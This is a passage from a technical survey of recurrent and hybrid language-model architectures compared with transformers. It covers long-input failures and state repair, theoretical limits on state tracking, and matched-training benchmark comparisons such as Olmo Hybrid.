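| Output what followed a pair in texts longer than those in training | Mamba-2 does better than the transformer, especially if the pair comes first | Generalises poorly | Nearly perfect, with some decline at ten times the training length |

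A larger state helped Mamba and Mamba-2 on the first task, but even the largest versions learned it more slowly than the transformer. On the second task, no state size was enough.

The transformer learned all positions at about the same time, while the models with recurrent layers learned the beginning and end of the sequence first and then slowly worked inwards. Their vectors for neighbouring positions were also very similar, and the vectors for all 200 positions formed a spiral. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think this similarity slows learning, because the task requires the model to tell, for example, position 87 from position 88.

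Other test texts contained the same pair several times, each time with a different continuation. When the pair came before the text, Mamba-2 chose the continuation from the last section of the text more than 80% of the time. The transformer and the hybrid with alternating layers chose continuations from each section about equally often. All these texts are short and artificial, so the results are better evidence of what each design learns easily than of how large models handle documents.

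### Inputs longer than the training texts

A recurrent layer applies the same update at every token and needs no position numbers, so it can run on a text of any length, but its predictions may get worse as the text gets longer. The original Mamba models were trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In *Mamba Modulation*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured their perplexity on books. The perplexity of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 9.5 at 2,000 tokens to 116 at 16,000 and 1,479 at 64,000. For a Mamba model of similar size, it was only 17 at 16,000 tokens but reached 444 at 64,000.

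Losing old information can't explain these numbers, because a model that discarded everything except the last 2,000 tokens would stay close to 9.5. The older text must be making the model's predictions about the recent text worse.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, explain this with their unexplored states hypothesis. In training, every text starts from an empty state and stops at the same length, so the model only learns to use states that arise within that length. A longer text produces states that did not arise in training, and the rest of the network may not process them correctly.

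Suppose each token adds 1 to a number in the state, the decay factor is 0.9999, and the model was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. The number reaches about 1,850 by the end of a training text. On a longer text it keeps growing towards 10,000, more than five times its highest value in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found milder growth in a real Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, where the spread of values in the state almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192.

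Two of their findings fit this explanation well. Models trained on longer texts generalised better, and a model that generalised well early in training could lose that ability if training on short texts continued. They also compared a model's predictions from a full text with those from only the recent part. In models that failed on long texts, removing the first tokens changed the output considerably, even when those tokens were thousands of positions back and should hardly have mattered.

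*Stuffed Mamba*, a 2024 paper, gives a related explanation based on forgetting. According to Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's summary, it argues that the state is too large for the short training texts, so the model can keep everything it reads and never has to learn to forget. On a longer text, old content then accumulates until the model breaks down, which researchers call state collapse. The two explanations are compatible, since a state overfull with old content is also one that the model did not encounter in training.

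Other researchers worry about the opposite problem, that decay shrinks the weight of old tokens towards zero on a long text. DeciMamba and LongMamba try to prevent this by skipping less important tokens, and MambaExtend by rescaling the step sizes.

Lu and colleagues argue that both problems occur in the same model because some parts of the state decay very slowly and others very fast. They measured the size of the state in each layer of a Mamba-2 model on mathematical texts. As the input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the largest value rose from 131 to 1,331 and the smallest fell from 0.0046 to 0.0007.

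### Repairing the state

If unfamiliar states are the problem, training the model on such states should fix it. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested this by training Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, while changing the state at the start of each text.

Filling the state with random noise helped a model with 370 million parameters slightly and did nothing for larger ones. Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states worked much better in models with 370 and 780 million parameters but failed in one with 1.3 billion. Starting each text with the state left over from an unrelated text worked at every size, for inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. With 500 training steps, the improvement extended to 128,000 tokens, although no training text was longer than 2,048 tokens.

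The training helped more the closer the starting states were to real ones, which supports the hypothesis. The results also count against the idea that large values in the state are harmful in themselves, because after the successful training the state was larger than before at almost every position, but it no longer changed much with length.

Lu and colleagues repair trained models without changing their ordinary parameters. They multiply the matrix A, which sets the decay rates, by one factor per layer, and choose the factors using 20 sample texts of the desired length. MambaExtend does the same with the step size Δ, which affects how strongly the model writes new input into its state as well as how fast the state decays. The table shows the perplexity of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model on books.

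| Method | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.52 | 115.65 | 1,479.45 |
| LongMamba | 10.12 | 11.61 | 13.55 |
| Rescaled step size (MambaExtend) | 4.34 | 5.00 | 27.50 |
| Rescaled A | 4.38 | 3.28 | 4.72 |

Rescaling A prevents the breakdown in this model. But both rescaling methods also cut perplexity by more than half at 2,000 tokens, where length isn't a problem, so part of the improvement must have another cause. Perhaps the scaling factors also adapt the model to this kind of text.

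Low perplexity on a long text doesn't prove that the model remembers the beginning, since it can predict most words from the last few paragraphs. On LongBench, a set of practical tasks with long documents, rescaling A raised a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model's average score from 8.8 to 15.0, which is still very low. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu got better results on a much easier task, finding a five-digit code in a long text. A single code takes up very little of the state. After fine-tuning on texts of 2,048 tokens with realistic noise in the starting state, a 780-million-parameter model found the code every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. When a small model had to copy strings three times as long as those in training, starting from leftover states raised the share of correct characters from 27% to only 47%.

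Adapting a model to long texts may also worsen its performance at other lengths. *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (2026) reports that Mamba adjusts to the lengths it sees in training instead of learning one method that works for all lengths, so better performance at some lengths comes with worse performance at others.

Delta-rule layers can also become numerically unstable on long texts, because they multiply the state by a matrix at every token and small amplifications can build up. *KDA+* (2026) changes how the layer erases old content so that repeated updates can't amplify the state, but this doesn't increase how much the state can store.

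### How transformers fail on long inputs

Transformers also have trouble with texts longer than those in training. With rotary position embedding, these texts produce rotation angles that the model was not trained on. In Jelassi and colleagues' copying test, this encoding generalised much worse than two alternatives, one of which gave the model no position information. In Pantazopoulos and colleagues' lookup test, transformers with rotary embedding did worse than Mamba-2 on texts longer than those in training.

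Developers deal with this by rescaling the angles so that long distances fall within the familiar range, and often by training the model a little more. According to Lu and colleagues, this sometimes extends the usable length up to tenfold. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) notes that transformers typically still need some training on long texts. So neither design handles very long inputs without preparation, and it would be unfair to compare a transformer already adapted to long texts with a Mamba model that hasn't been.

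Once a transformer can handle the distances in a long input, it can look up any earlier token in its cache. Repairing a recurrent model makes its state readable again, but can't recover details that the layer didn't store or has since overwritten.

Attention with a fixed amount of memory, such as sliding-window attention, also loses old details. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared sliding-window attention with recurrent layers in hybrids that also kept some full attention layers. The hybrids with recurrent layers scored at least 5.5% higher, in relative terms, on long-context tests, even when the window used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. The full attention layers can look up exact details, and a compressed summary of the whole text seems to complement them better than an exact copy of its last part.

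## Can recurrent layers follow changes that transformers cannot?

State tracking means keeping a correct record of something's current condition through a series of changes. The simplest example is parity, where a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to output whether the number of 1s is odd or even. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares this to a light switch that every 1 flips and every 0 leaves alone. A harder example is the cup game. A ball lies under one of several cups, the text lists which cups change places, and the model has to output where the ball ends up.

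Mamba and most related SSMs do not, in general, share the older LSTMs' ability to do both tasks, although they are also recurrent. A recurrent network only has to store the switch's setting or the ball's position and update it at each step. Whether a layer can do this depends on how it lets each token change the old state.

The cup game is harder than parity because the order of the swaps matters, whereas parity depends only on the number of flips. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 moves it to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2.

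### TC0 and NC1

Complexity theorists describe this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow only as a power of the input's length. The gates include threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Parity, the problem of telling whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. One layer of gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A second layer uses those results to check for exactly one, exactly three, exactly five and so on, and a last gate checks whether any of these exact counts matched.

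NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has only two inputs and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the input's length adds a fixed number of layers of gates. NC1 contains everything in TC0, and most researchers believe it also contains problems that are not in TC0.

The cup game with five cups is among the hardest problems in NC1. Barrington proved in 1989 that any NC1 problem can be restated as a series of rearrangements of five objects, so a fixed-depth circuit for five cups would make the two classes equal. A fixed-depth solution exists for three or four cups.

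A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, because attention processes all tokens at once and each layer adds a constant amount of depth.

### Why Mamba is in the same class

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba have the same limit. Mamba multiplies each earlier input's contribution to the state by a series of decay factors, which are ordinary numbers. A fixed-depth circuit can multiply or add up a long list of numbers, so it can compute every state directly rather than token by token. S4 uses a full matrix, but the matrix is the same at every token, and a fixed-depth circuit can also compute powers of a fixed-size matrix.

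The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Under these assumptions, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, no S4 or Mamba model can play the five-cup game on texts of every length. The same limit applies to following a chess game when the text gives only the squares each piece leaves and enters, and to running some simple programs.

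The argument fails if each token can select its own full matrix. Unlike with numbers, the order in which matrices are multiplied can change the result, and some matrices represent exactly the rearrangements in the cup game. Merrill and colleagues modified S4 to build such a layer and proved that a single layer can solve the five-cup problem. A scan can still compute it in parallel, but this requires the heavy computation that led Martin and Cundy to use only diagonal matrices.

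They also trained small models on three tasks. In the first, each token was one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, and the model had to output the combined rearrangement after every token. This is as hard as the task with all 120 rearrangements. The second task also used 60 elements whose order matters, but it is in TC0. The third was addition on a clock with 60 hours, where order doesn't matter.

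A simple nonlinear recurrent network and the modified S4 learned all three tasks with one layer at every length tested. In the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. The theory predicts this for the first task but not for the second. The second result means that either these models can express only part of TC0 or training doesn't find the solution. S4 and Mamba had a small practical advantage, since the transformer never needed fewer layers than they did and often needed more.

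### Parity needs a negative factor

Mamba fails even at parity, so its limits are narrower than TC0. Yet a state of one number is enough for the task if a token may multiply it by −1:

- For a 0, the layer multiplies the state by 1 and adds nothing.
- For a 1, it multiplies the state by −1 and adds 1.

If the state starts at 0, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The last state is 1 because the string has an odd number of 1s.

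Now suppose the factor has to lie between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, and the string consists only of 1s. If the factor is 0.5 and the layer adds 1 each time, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. Each change is half the size of the last and soon becomes too small for the computer to represent, so the state stays the same while the correct answer keeps alternating. With a factor of exactly 1, the layer can count the 1s, but in the common 16-bit format the count gets stuck at 2,048 because adding 1 rounds back down. Even well below that limit, the rest of the network would have to learn to tell odd counts from even ones at every size.

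When a matrix only scales a vector, the scaling factor is an eigenvalue. If all the eigenvalues of a recurrent model's transition matrices are real and none is negative, no fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length with finite precision. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) proved this for diagonal layers in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to other transition matrices, including DeltaNet's, in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*.

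A small repair extends the eigenvalues' range from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In Mamba, the decay factor s becomes 2s − 1, and in DeltaNet, the write strength β becomes 2β when the layer erases. Repeated updates still can't amplify the state, because no factor is larger than 1 in magnitude, and the layer needs no extra computation.

### Swapping cups with the delta rule

Negative factors help delta-rule layers more than they help Mamba. At β = 2, a delta-rule layer applies a reflection, which can swap two entries of the state. If a ball is under the first of three cups, its position can be written as (1, 0, 0). With the key k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ turns this into (0, 1, 0), which puts the ball under the second cup. A ball under the third cup would stay where it is. For each token that announces a swap, the layer only has to produce the right key.

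A rearrangement that moves m objects takes at most m − 1 swaps, so a layer could handle it by applying m − 1 delta-rule steps for one token. Grazzi and colleagues proved that models whose layers apply several such steps per token can solve any task that a machine with a finite number of conditions and fixed rules can solve. This is much more than TC0 is believed to allow. But in the worst case, the number of layers in their construction grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and applying several steps per token makes each layer slower.

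They then trained models to track rearrangements of five objects over sequences of 32 tokens. When every token was a single swap or no change, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer one with the ordinary range stayed accurate only slightly beyond the training length. When a token could be any of the 120 rearrangements, every model failed completely before length 30. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range stay accurate for about 50 rearrangements. Mamba did poorly in every version.

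### Rotations

Reflections in a single direction can only alternate a state between two values. Counting in threes requires a state that returns to its starting point after three steps, for example by turning 120° each time. Grazzi and colleagues proved that a model cannot count in threes at every sequence length if its transition matrices, and their products across several tokens, have only real eigenvalues.

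Mamba-3 can perform the necessary rotations because its state is complex-valued. Lahoti and colleagues tested it on parity and on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding and multiplying on a clock. The table combines their results with those of Grazzi and colleagues. Both groups trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The ranges in the table are eigenvalue ranges.

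| Model | Tested by | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Grazzi and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | Grazzi and colleagues | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | Grazzi and colleagues | 100 | 24 | 12 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | Grazzi and colleagues | 2 | 31 | 19 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | Grazzi and colleagues | 100 | 97 | 26 |
| Mamba-2 | Lahoti and colleagues | 1 | 48 | 1 |
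| Mamba-3 | Lahoti and colleagues | 100 | 99 | 88 |
| Gated DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | Lahoti and colleagues | 100 | 99 | 94 |

Without its rotations, Mamba-3 scored close to 0 on all three tasks.

These scores depend a good deal on the set-up. Grazzi and colleagues reported the best of three runs, and Lahoti and colleagues used three layers for Mamba-3. *FLASH PD-SSM* (Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues, 2026) averaged five runs of two-layer models. In those runs, Mamba-3 got only 76.5% of parity answers right, where guessing gives 50%, and DeltaNet with the wider range got 97.7%. So Mamba-3 can represent parity, but it doesn't reliably learn to do so in training.

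Mamba-3 also remains in TC0. It rotates fixed pairs of numbers, and two rotations of the same pair give the same result in either order. This lets it track switches and clocks but not five shuffled cups. Lahoti and colleagues describe its state tracking as mainly the kind within TC0.

Complex KDA, from September 2026, goes further because its rotations aren't limited to fixed pairs of numbers. Siems and colleagues proved that one layer can track any system whose changes match the rotations of a solid object in three dimensions. This includes every shuffle of three or four cups and the 60 even shuffles of five. Tracking those 60 is as hard as any problem in NC1. One layer can't track all 120 shuffles of five if each token may be any of them, though the proof assumes that the update never enlarges the state and that only a finite number of states occur. Three layers can, which is one fewer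 than the known construction for Gated DeltaNet uses.

In the experiments, one-layer models trained on sequences of up to 32 tokens learned three-cup shuffles and continued to work on much longer sequences. They also did well with four cups, though accuracy fell at long lengths. The other versions of Kimi Delta Attention failed at both. When only β or only the decay factors had the wider range, the model scored about what it would with three cups by tracking only whether the number of swaps was odd or even.

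Models with the usual random starting weights didn't learn the even shuffles of five cups, even though the proof shows that a solution exists. A smaller model that started near the solution from the proof did learn the task and handled longer sequences. This suggests that the difficulty lies in finding the solution, although the two models also differed in other ways.

### A task that favours hybrids

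Some state tracking requires only overwriting a stored value, which ordinary decay factors can do. In the flip-flop task, a model reads a text containing instructions to store a bit, instructions to ignore, and requests to recall the last stored bit. A Mamba layer can clear its state and write the new bit. A transformer has to put nearly all its attention on the most recent store instruction, however far back it is, among many similar instructions. Sarrof and colleagues proved that SSMs handle this task easily and describe it as one on which transformers are known to fail.

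*Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of tracking with recall. Its version of selective copying uses N number tokens, #1 to #N, and M other tokens. The model has to find the last number token in the text, say #3, and output the third token from the end. For "a b #3 c d e" the answer is c.

For a text of length L, they proved three things:

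- There are input distributions on which any pure recurrent model that is right 90% of the time needs a total state on the order of N log M bits.
- Any pure transformer that is right 90% of the time needs attention windows that add up to the order of L tokens across its layers.
- A hybrid with one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer solves every input with a window on the order of N tokens.

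The first proof resembles the counting argument about copying. If the number comes after the other tokens, almost any of the last N tokens could be the answer, so the state has to preserve them all. Stacking recurrent layers doesn't avoid this, because the stack is equivalent to one layer whose state combines theirs. For the transformer, suppose the last number is at the beginning of the text. A layer with a window of W tokens can move information at most W places, so the windows together have to span the text.

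In the hybrid, the Mamba layer stores the latest number and attaches it to every token, and the attention layer then attends to the token that many places back. For a text of a million tokens with numbers up to 1,000, the transformer's attention windows must cover on the order of a million tokens, compared with about a thousand for the hybrid.

The hybrid's advantage over the pure recurrent model is smaller than it first appears, because its attention window also holds about N tokens, so it stores no less than the recurrent model has to. It does save parameters, since a longer window needs hardly any more of them, while Cooper and colleagues assume that a recurrent layer's size grows with its state. A transformer with full attention meets its own bound with a single layer. For transformers, the theorem is about the size of the cache and doesn't show that they can't do the task.

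In training, hybrids with about 2,000 parameters reached perfect accuracy, while pure models with six times as many reached about 90%. But a hybrid with attention first did no better than the pure models. These models are tiny, and Cooper and colleagues list the synthetic tasks and the restricted kinds of attention as limitations.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that models combining attention with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Trained hybrids learned to solve such problems.

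### What this means for real models

The limits on transformers apply to what a model can do before it writes anything. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a nonlinear recurrent layer, states the TC0 result explicitly for transformers without chain of thought. A transformer that writes out the arrangement of the cups after every swap has a much easier task, because each step only requires looking up the last arrangement it wrote and the next swap in the list. That takes a fixed amount of work, and every token the model writes adds another pass through all its layers. Transformers can therefore follow a long series of changes by writing out each step, but a thousand swaps require a thousand written arrangements. A suitable recurrent layer can update its state as it reads, without writing anything, which also matters for monitoring.

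The theorems also concern texts of unlimited length, but real models have a maximum length. A model can combine swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, as in a parallel scan, so a million swaps take 20 rounds. If a transformer needed only a few layers per round, 60 or 90 layers would be enough, so the theory doesn't rule out success at any length people use. The stronger evidence against transformers is that small ones learn these tasks badly. Grazzi and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned shortcuts that failed on sequences of other lengths.

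A linear recurrent layer can't correct small errors in its state, so they can build up. If the layer should rotate its state by 180° for each flip of a switch but rotates it by 179.9°, the error reaches 90° after 900 flips, and the state no longer shows which way the switch is set. Siems and colleagues cite recent work that identifies this build-up as a limit on long-range state tracking. An LSTM's nonlinear gates can push a slightly wrong state back towards the right one.

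Changes in ordinary text are often easier to follow than the five cups. If a story names the ring each time someone moves it, attention can find the ring's location by looking up the last mention. Merrill and colleagues note that the format matters in this way, and that one well-known test, which describes objects moving between boxes, isn't among the hardest problems in NC1.

Carzaniga and colleagues used a longer version of this test on Granite 4 and Nemotron-H, two families of large hybrids built mainly from Mamba-2 and attention layers. They froze each model, inserted up to four new recurrent layers and trained only those layers on texts with at most 6 changes, then tested on texts with up to 26. Their own layer, FLASH PD-SSM, selects one of several learned tables at each token, and that table determines where each entry of the state moves. One such layer can represent any machine with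 a finite number of conditions, provided the layer's state has an entry for each condition.

| Inserted layer | Granite 4, 3 billion parameters | Granite 4, 7 billion | Nemotron-H, 9 billion | Nemotron-H, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 85.3% | 87.7% | 79.9% | 89.1% |
| Mamba-3 | 85.3% | 77.1% | Unstable training | 82.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.1% | 88.6% | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| FLASH PD-SSM | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

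FLASH PD-SSM did best in all four models, beating Mamba-2 by 10 points in one and by less than 3 in two others. Mamba-2 did well here even though it scores close to chance on parity. Mamba-3, which has a more expressive state, did worse than Mamba-2 in the two largest models where both could be trained. A layer's theoretical expressiveness is therefore a poor guide to how well it will follow events in a story.

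Many large hybrids don't allow negative eigenvalues. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, does, but its developers note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not. The recurrent layers in those three models can't solve parity for inputs of every length on their own, so any ability to do so has to come from the attention layers or from what the models write down.

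## Do they match transformers when both are trained alike?

In the Olmo Hybrid study, Merrill and colleagues measured an average score of 33.7% on a set of mathematics tests for Falcon Mamba, a pure recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, and 67.2% for the transformer Qwen3-8B. The difference can't be attributed to attention, because Qwen3's developers trained on 36 trillion tokens and Falcon Mamba's on about 6 trillion. Olmo 3, a transformer close to Falcon Mamba in size and number of training tokens, scores 54.6%, but its developers used different texts.

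### What has to be equal

To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers have to train both models themselves, with the same data, number of parameters, amount of computation and care in tuning. They usually can't match all four at once. For example, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) compared models of about 1 billion parameters at Meta. A Mamba-2 layer in that study has 2.5 times as many parameters as an attention layer, so the transformer got 16 blocks and the Mamba-2 model only 13. The Mamba-2 model also needed about 18% less computation for the same text.

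That last difference changed which model did better. When both models read 60 billion tokens, the transformer had the lower loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on new text, at 2.750 against 2.758 for Mamba-2. When both used the same amount of computation, Mamba-2 could read 73 billion tokens, and its loss fell to 2.736. Both comparisons are fair, but equal tokens is the better test if good text is scarce, and equal computation is better if processors are scarce.

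Tuning is harder to check from outside. Bae and colleagues mention recent findings that Mamba-2 beats Gated DeltaNet once two of Mamba-2's parameters get correct random starting values. A researcher who overlooked this would blame the Mamba-2 layer for a mistake in the set-up.

Early claims usually lacked at least one of these conditions. Matched comparisons of Mamba with transformers used fewer than 3 billion parameters and less than a trillion tokens, and when developers scaled hybrids past 7 billion parameters, they didn't train an equivalent transformer for as long. *Jamba* (2024), which introduced one of these hybrids, reports matched runs by its designers. The hybrid beat both a pure transformer and a pure Mamba model at 1.3 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, and again at 7 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens. But the second run used only about 7 tokens per parameter, roughly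 a third of the usual rule of thumb for efficient training.

### NVIDIA's comparison at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the first large-scale matched comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with a little over 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same settings. On five common tests of everyday reasoning and school science, the three scored nearly the same, at 67.9%, 68.1% and 68.6% respectively.

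On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the transformer scored 46.3% with five solved examples in the prompt, while Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%. Guessing gives 25%. The test's format caused the gap. MMLU normally lists four answers labelled A to D and asks for the letter. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the list and checked which full answer each model gave the highest probability, all three scored between 38% and 39.3%. The pure recurrent models had the knowledge but hadn't learned to connect an answer with its letter.

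More training fixed most of this. The researchers retrained the transformer and Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens and added a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers.

| Test, after 3.5 trillion tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five common tests | 68.1% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| MMLU, no examples | 45.7% | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| MMLU, five examples | 50.1% | 48.7% | 53.6% |
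| Average of all 12 short tests | 53.2% | 54.7% | 55.8% |

With the extra training, the pure Mamba-2 model now beat the transformer on average. It was still worse at in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). Five examples raised the transformer's MMLU score by 4.4 points and Mamba-2's by 1.5. Mamba-2 also still made recall mistakes in phone books longer than about 1,000 tokens.

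The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 tests. On MMLU, the best-known of them, however, it trailed until about 1.5 trillion training tokens. If the researchers had stopped at a trillion, they would have found the transformer ahead on that test.

The long-input results were mixed. After further training on texts of about 32,000 tokens, the transformer led slightly on nine tasks with real documents (45.6% against 44.2%), mostly because it did better on questions whose answers are spread over several documents. On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks, the hybrid led by 69.9% to 56.5%. Nearly half of that lead comes from one task on which the transformer scored 0.35%, because it tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt.

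The hybrid was also more sensitive to small changes in prompt wording. On one question-answering test, the hybrid's score ranged from 10.6 to 16.2 depending on the prompt, while the corresponding transformer's ranged from 15.3 to 17.7. Most of the prompts for the real-document tasks came from a benchmark whose developers had optimised them for transformers, which may explain some of the hybrid's deficit.

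Dao and Gu, who designed Mamba, co-wrote the study. Li and Merrill (2026) point out in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* that the transformer and the hybrid differ not only in the use of Mamba-2 but also in normalisation, position encoding, attention configuration and activation functions. Any of these other differences could account for some of the 2.65-point lead.

### Olmo Hybrid's small models

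In April 2026, the Allen Institute for AI published a cleaner comparison. Merrill and colleagues trained each design at seven sizes, with the same data and optimiser settings, on up to 160 tokens per parameter. The table gives the results for the three largest sizes in bits per byte. A lower score is better because it means the model assigned higher probability to the correct answers to mathematics, coding and general questions, after adjusting for their length.

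| Model | 600 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.781 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.787 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Hybrid, 3 Mamba-2 layers per attention layer | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid, 1 Gated DeltaNet layer per attention layer | 0.787 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid, 3 Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
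| Hybrid, 7 Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer | 0.748 | 0.721 | 0.675 |

Pure Gated DeltaNet beat the transformer at every size, and adding attention to a quarter of the layers improved it slightly more. The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the ratio of recurrent to attention layers. At 1 billion parameters, even the Mamba-2 hybrid was worse than the transformer.

The sizes in the table are nominal. Merrill and colleagues kept the number of layers, the number of heads and the width the same, which gives a Gated DeltaNet layer more parameters than an attention layer. The "760-million" hybrids with three recurrent layers per attention layer have more than 930 million parameters, so some of their lead may come from their extra size.

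To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to the loss of each design, using the exact number of parameters N and of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A and B measure how much a design loses by having too few parameters and too little data, respectively. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. The differences in A and E were too small to be conclusive. The hybrid's B is only 12% lower, but because the exponent is small, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to shrink the last term to the same value.

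Merrill and colleagues project that a hybrid can match a transformer of the same size with 1.3 times fewer training tokens at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The 70-billion figure is a long extrapolation from models of about a billion parameters. The formula behind these projections predicted the final loss of both a transformer and a hybrid at 7 billion parameters to within 0.3%. Its prediction for a 32-billion-parameter transformer was off by 1.7%, which is more than the gap in loss between the two 7-billion-parameter models. For a fixed budget of 10²² operations, the confidence interval for the hybrid's advantage includes zero.

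### Olmo Hybrid at full size

Few groups can afford to train a large model twice to test an architecture. The institute already had Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion parameters, so it only had to train the hybrid. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

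The researchers replaced the three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers that use a sliding window of 4,096 tokens with Gated DeltaNet layers. Both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter. The experiment therefore compares Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, and a transformer with full attention in every layer might have done better than Olmo 3.

The table gives average scores in percent, first after pretraining and then after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected, high-quality data.

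| Test group | Olmo 3, pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions, written answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

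After pretraining, the hybrid was worse than the transformer at code and written answers, but after mid-training it was better in every area. The second comparison is less strict because, for the hybrid, the team used slightly different data, doubled the batch size and merged the results of two runs, as it had done for its larger 32-billion-parameter transformer.

Olmo Hybrid's lead over Olmo 3 on long inputs is also only partly due to its architecture. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0% and Olmo 3 scored 70.9%, but the developers had extended the two models to long texts by different methods. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9%, so the architecture accounts for about 6 of the 14 points.

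The hybrid kept only part of its lead after post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason at length and follow instructions. Merrill and colleagues used Olmo 3's post-training recipe almost unchanged. After training on long reasoning examples, the hybrid was 5.6 points ahead of Olmo 3 on MMLU but 2.4 and 3.4 points behind on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. A later stage trained both models to answer without reasoning first and to prefer better answers. After that stage, the hybrid scored 10.2% on AIME 2025 against Olmo 3's 20.4%, but it was 13 points ahead on a test of chat quality.

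The training recipe was designed for a transformer, and the researchers expect better results from data chosen for the hybrid. The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless the researchers switched off two software optimisations for speed, apparently because small rounding errors built up in the recurrent state. These problems may be temporary, but training both architectures the same way favours the transformer, because it has had years of adjustment that the hybrid hasn't.

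This is the most independent of the large comparisons, because the researchers didn't invent Gated DeltaNet and both models come from their own institute. They had a prior leaning, though, since Merrill had already argued from theory for more expressive recurrent layers.

### Mamba-3 and Kimi Linear

Lahoti and colleagues compared Mamba-3 with other models at four sizes, training each model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows results for the largest size, 1.5 billion parameters. The average covers seven standard language tests. SWDE and FDA test how well a model extracts facts from web pages and documents, respectively.

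| Model | Perplexity | Average | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8% | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7% | 30.7% | 23.7% |
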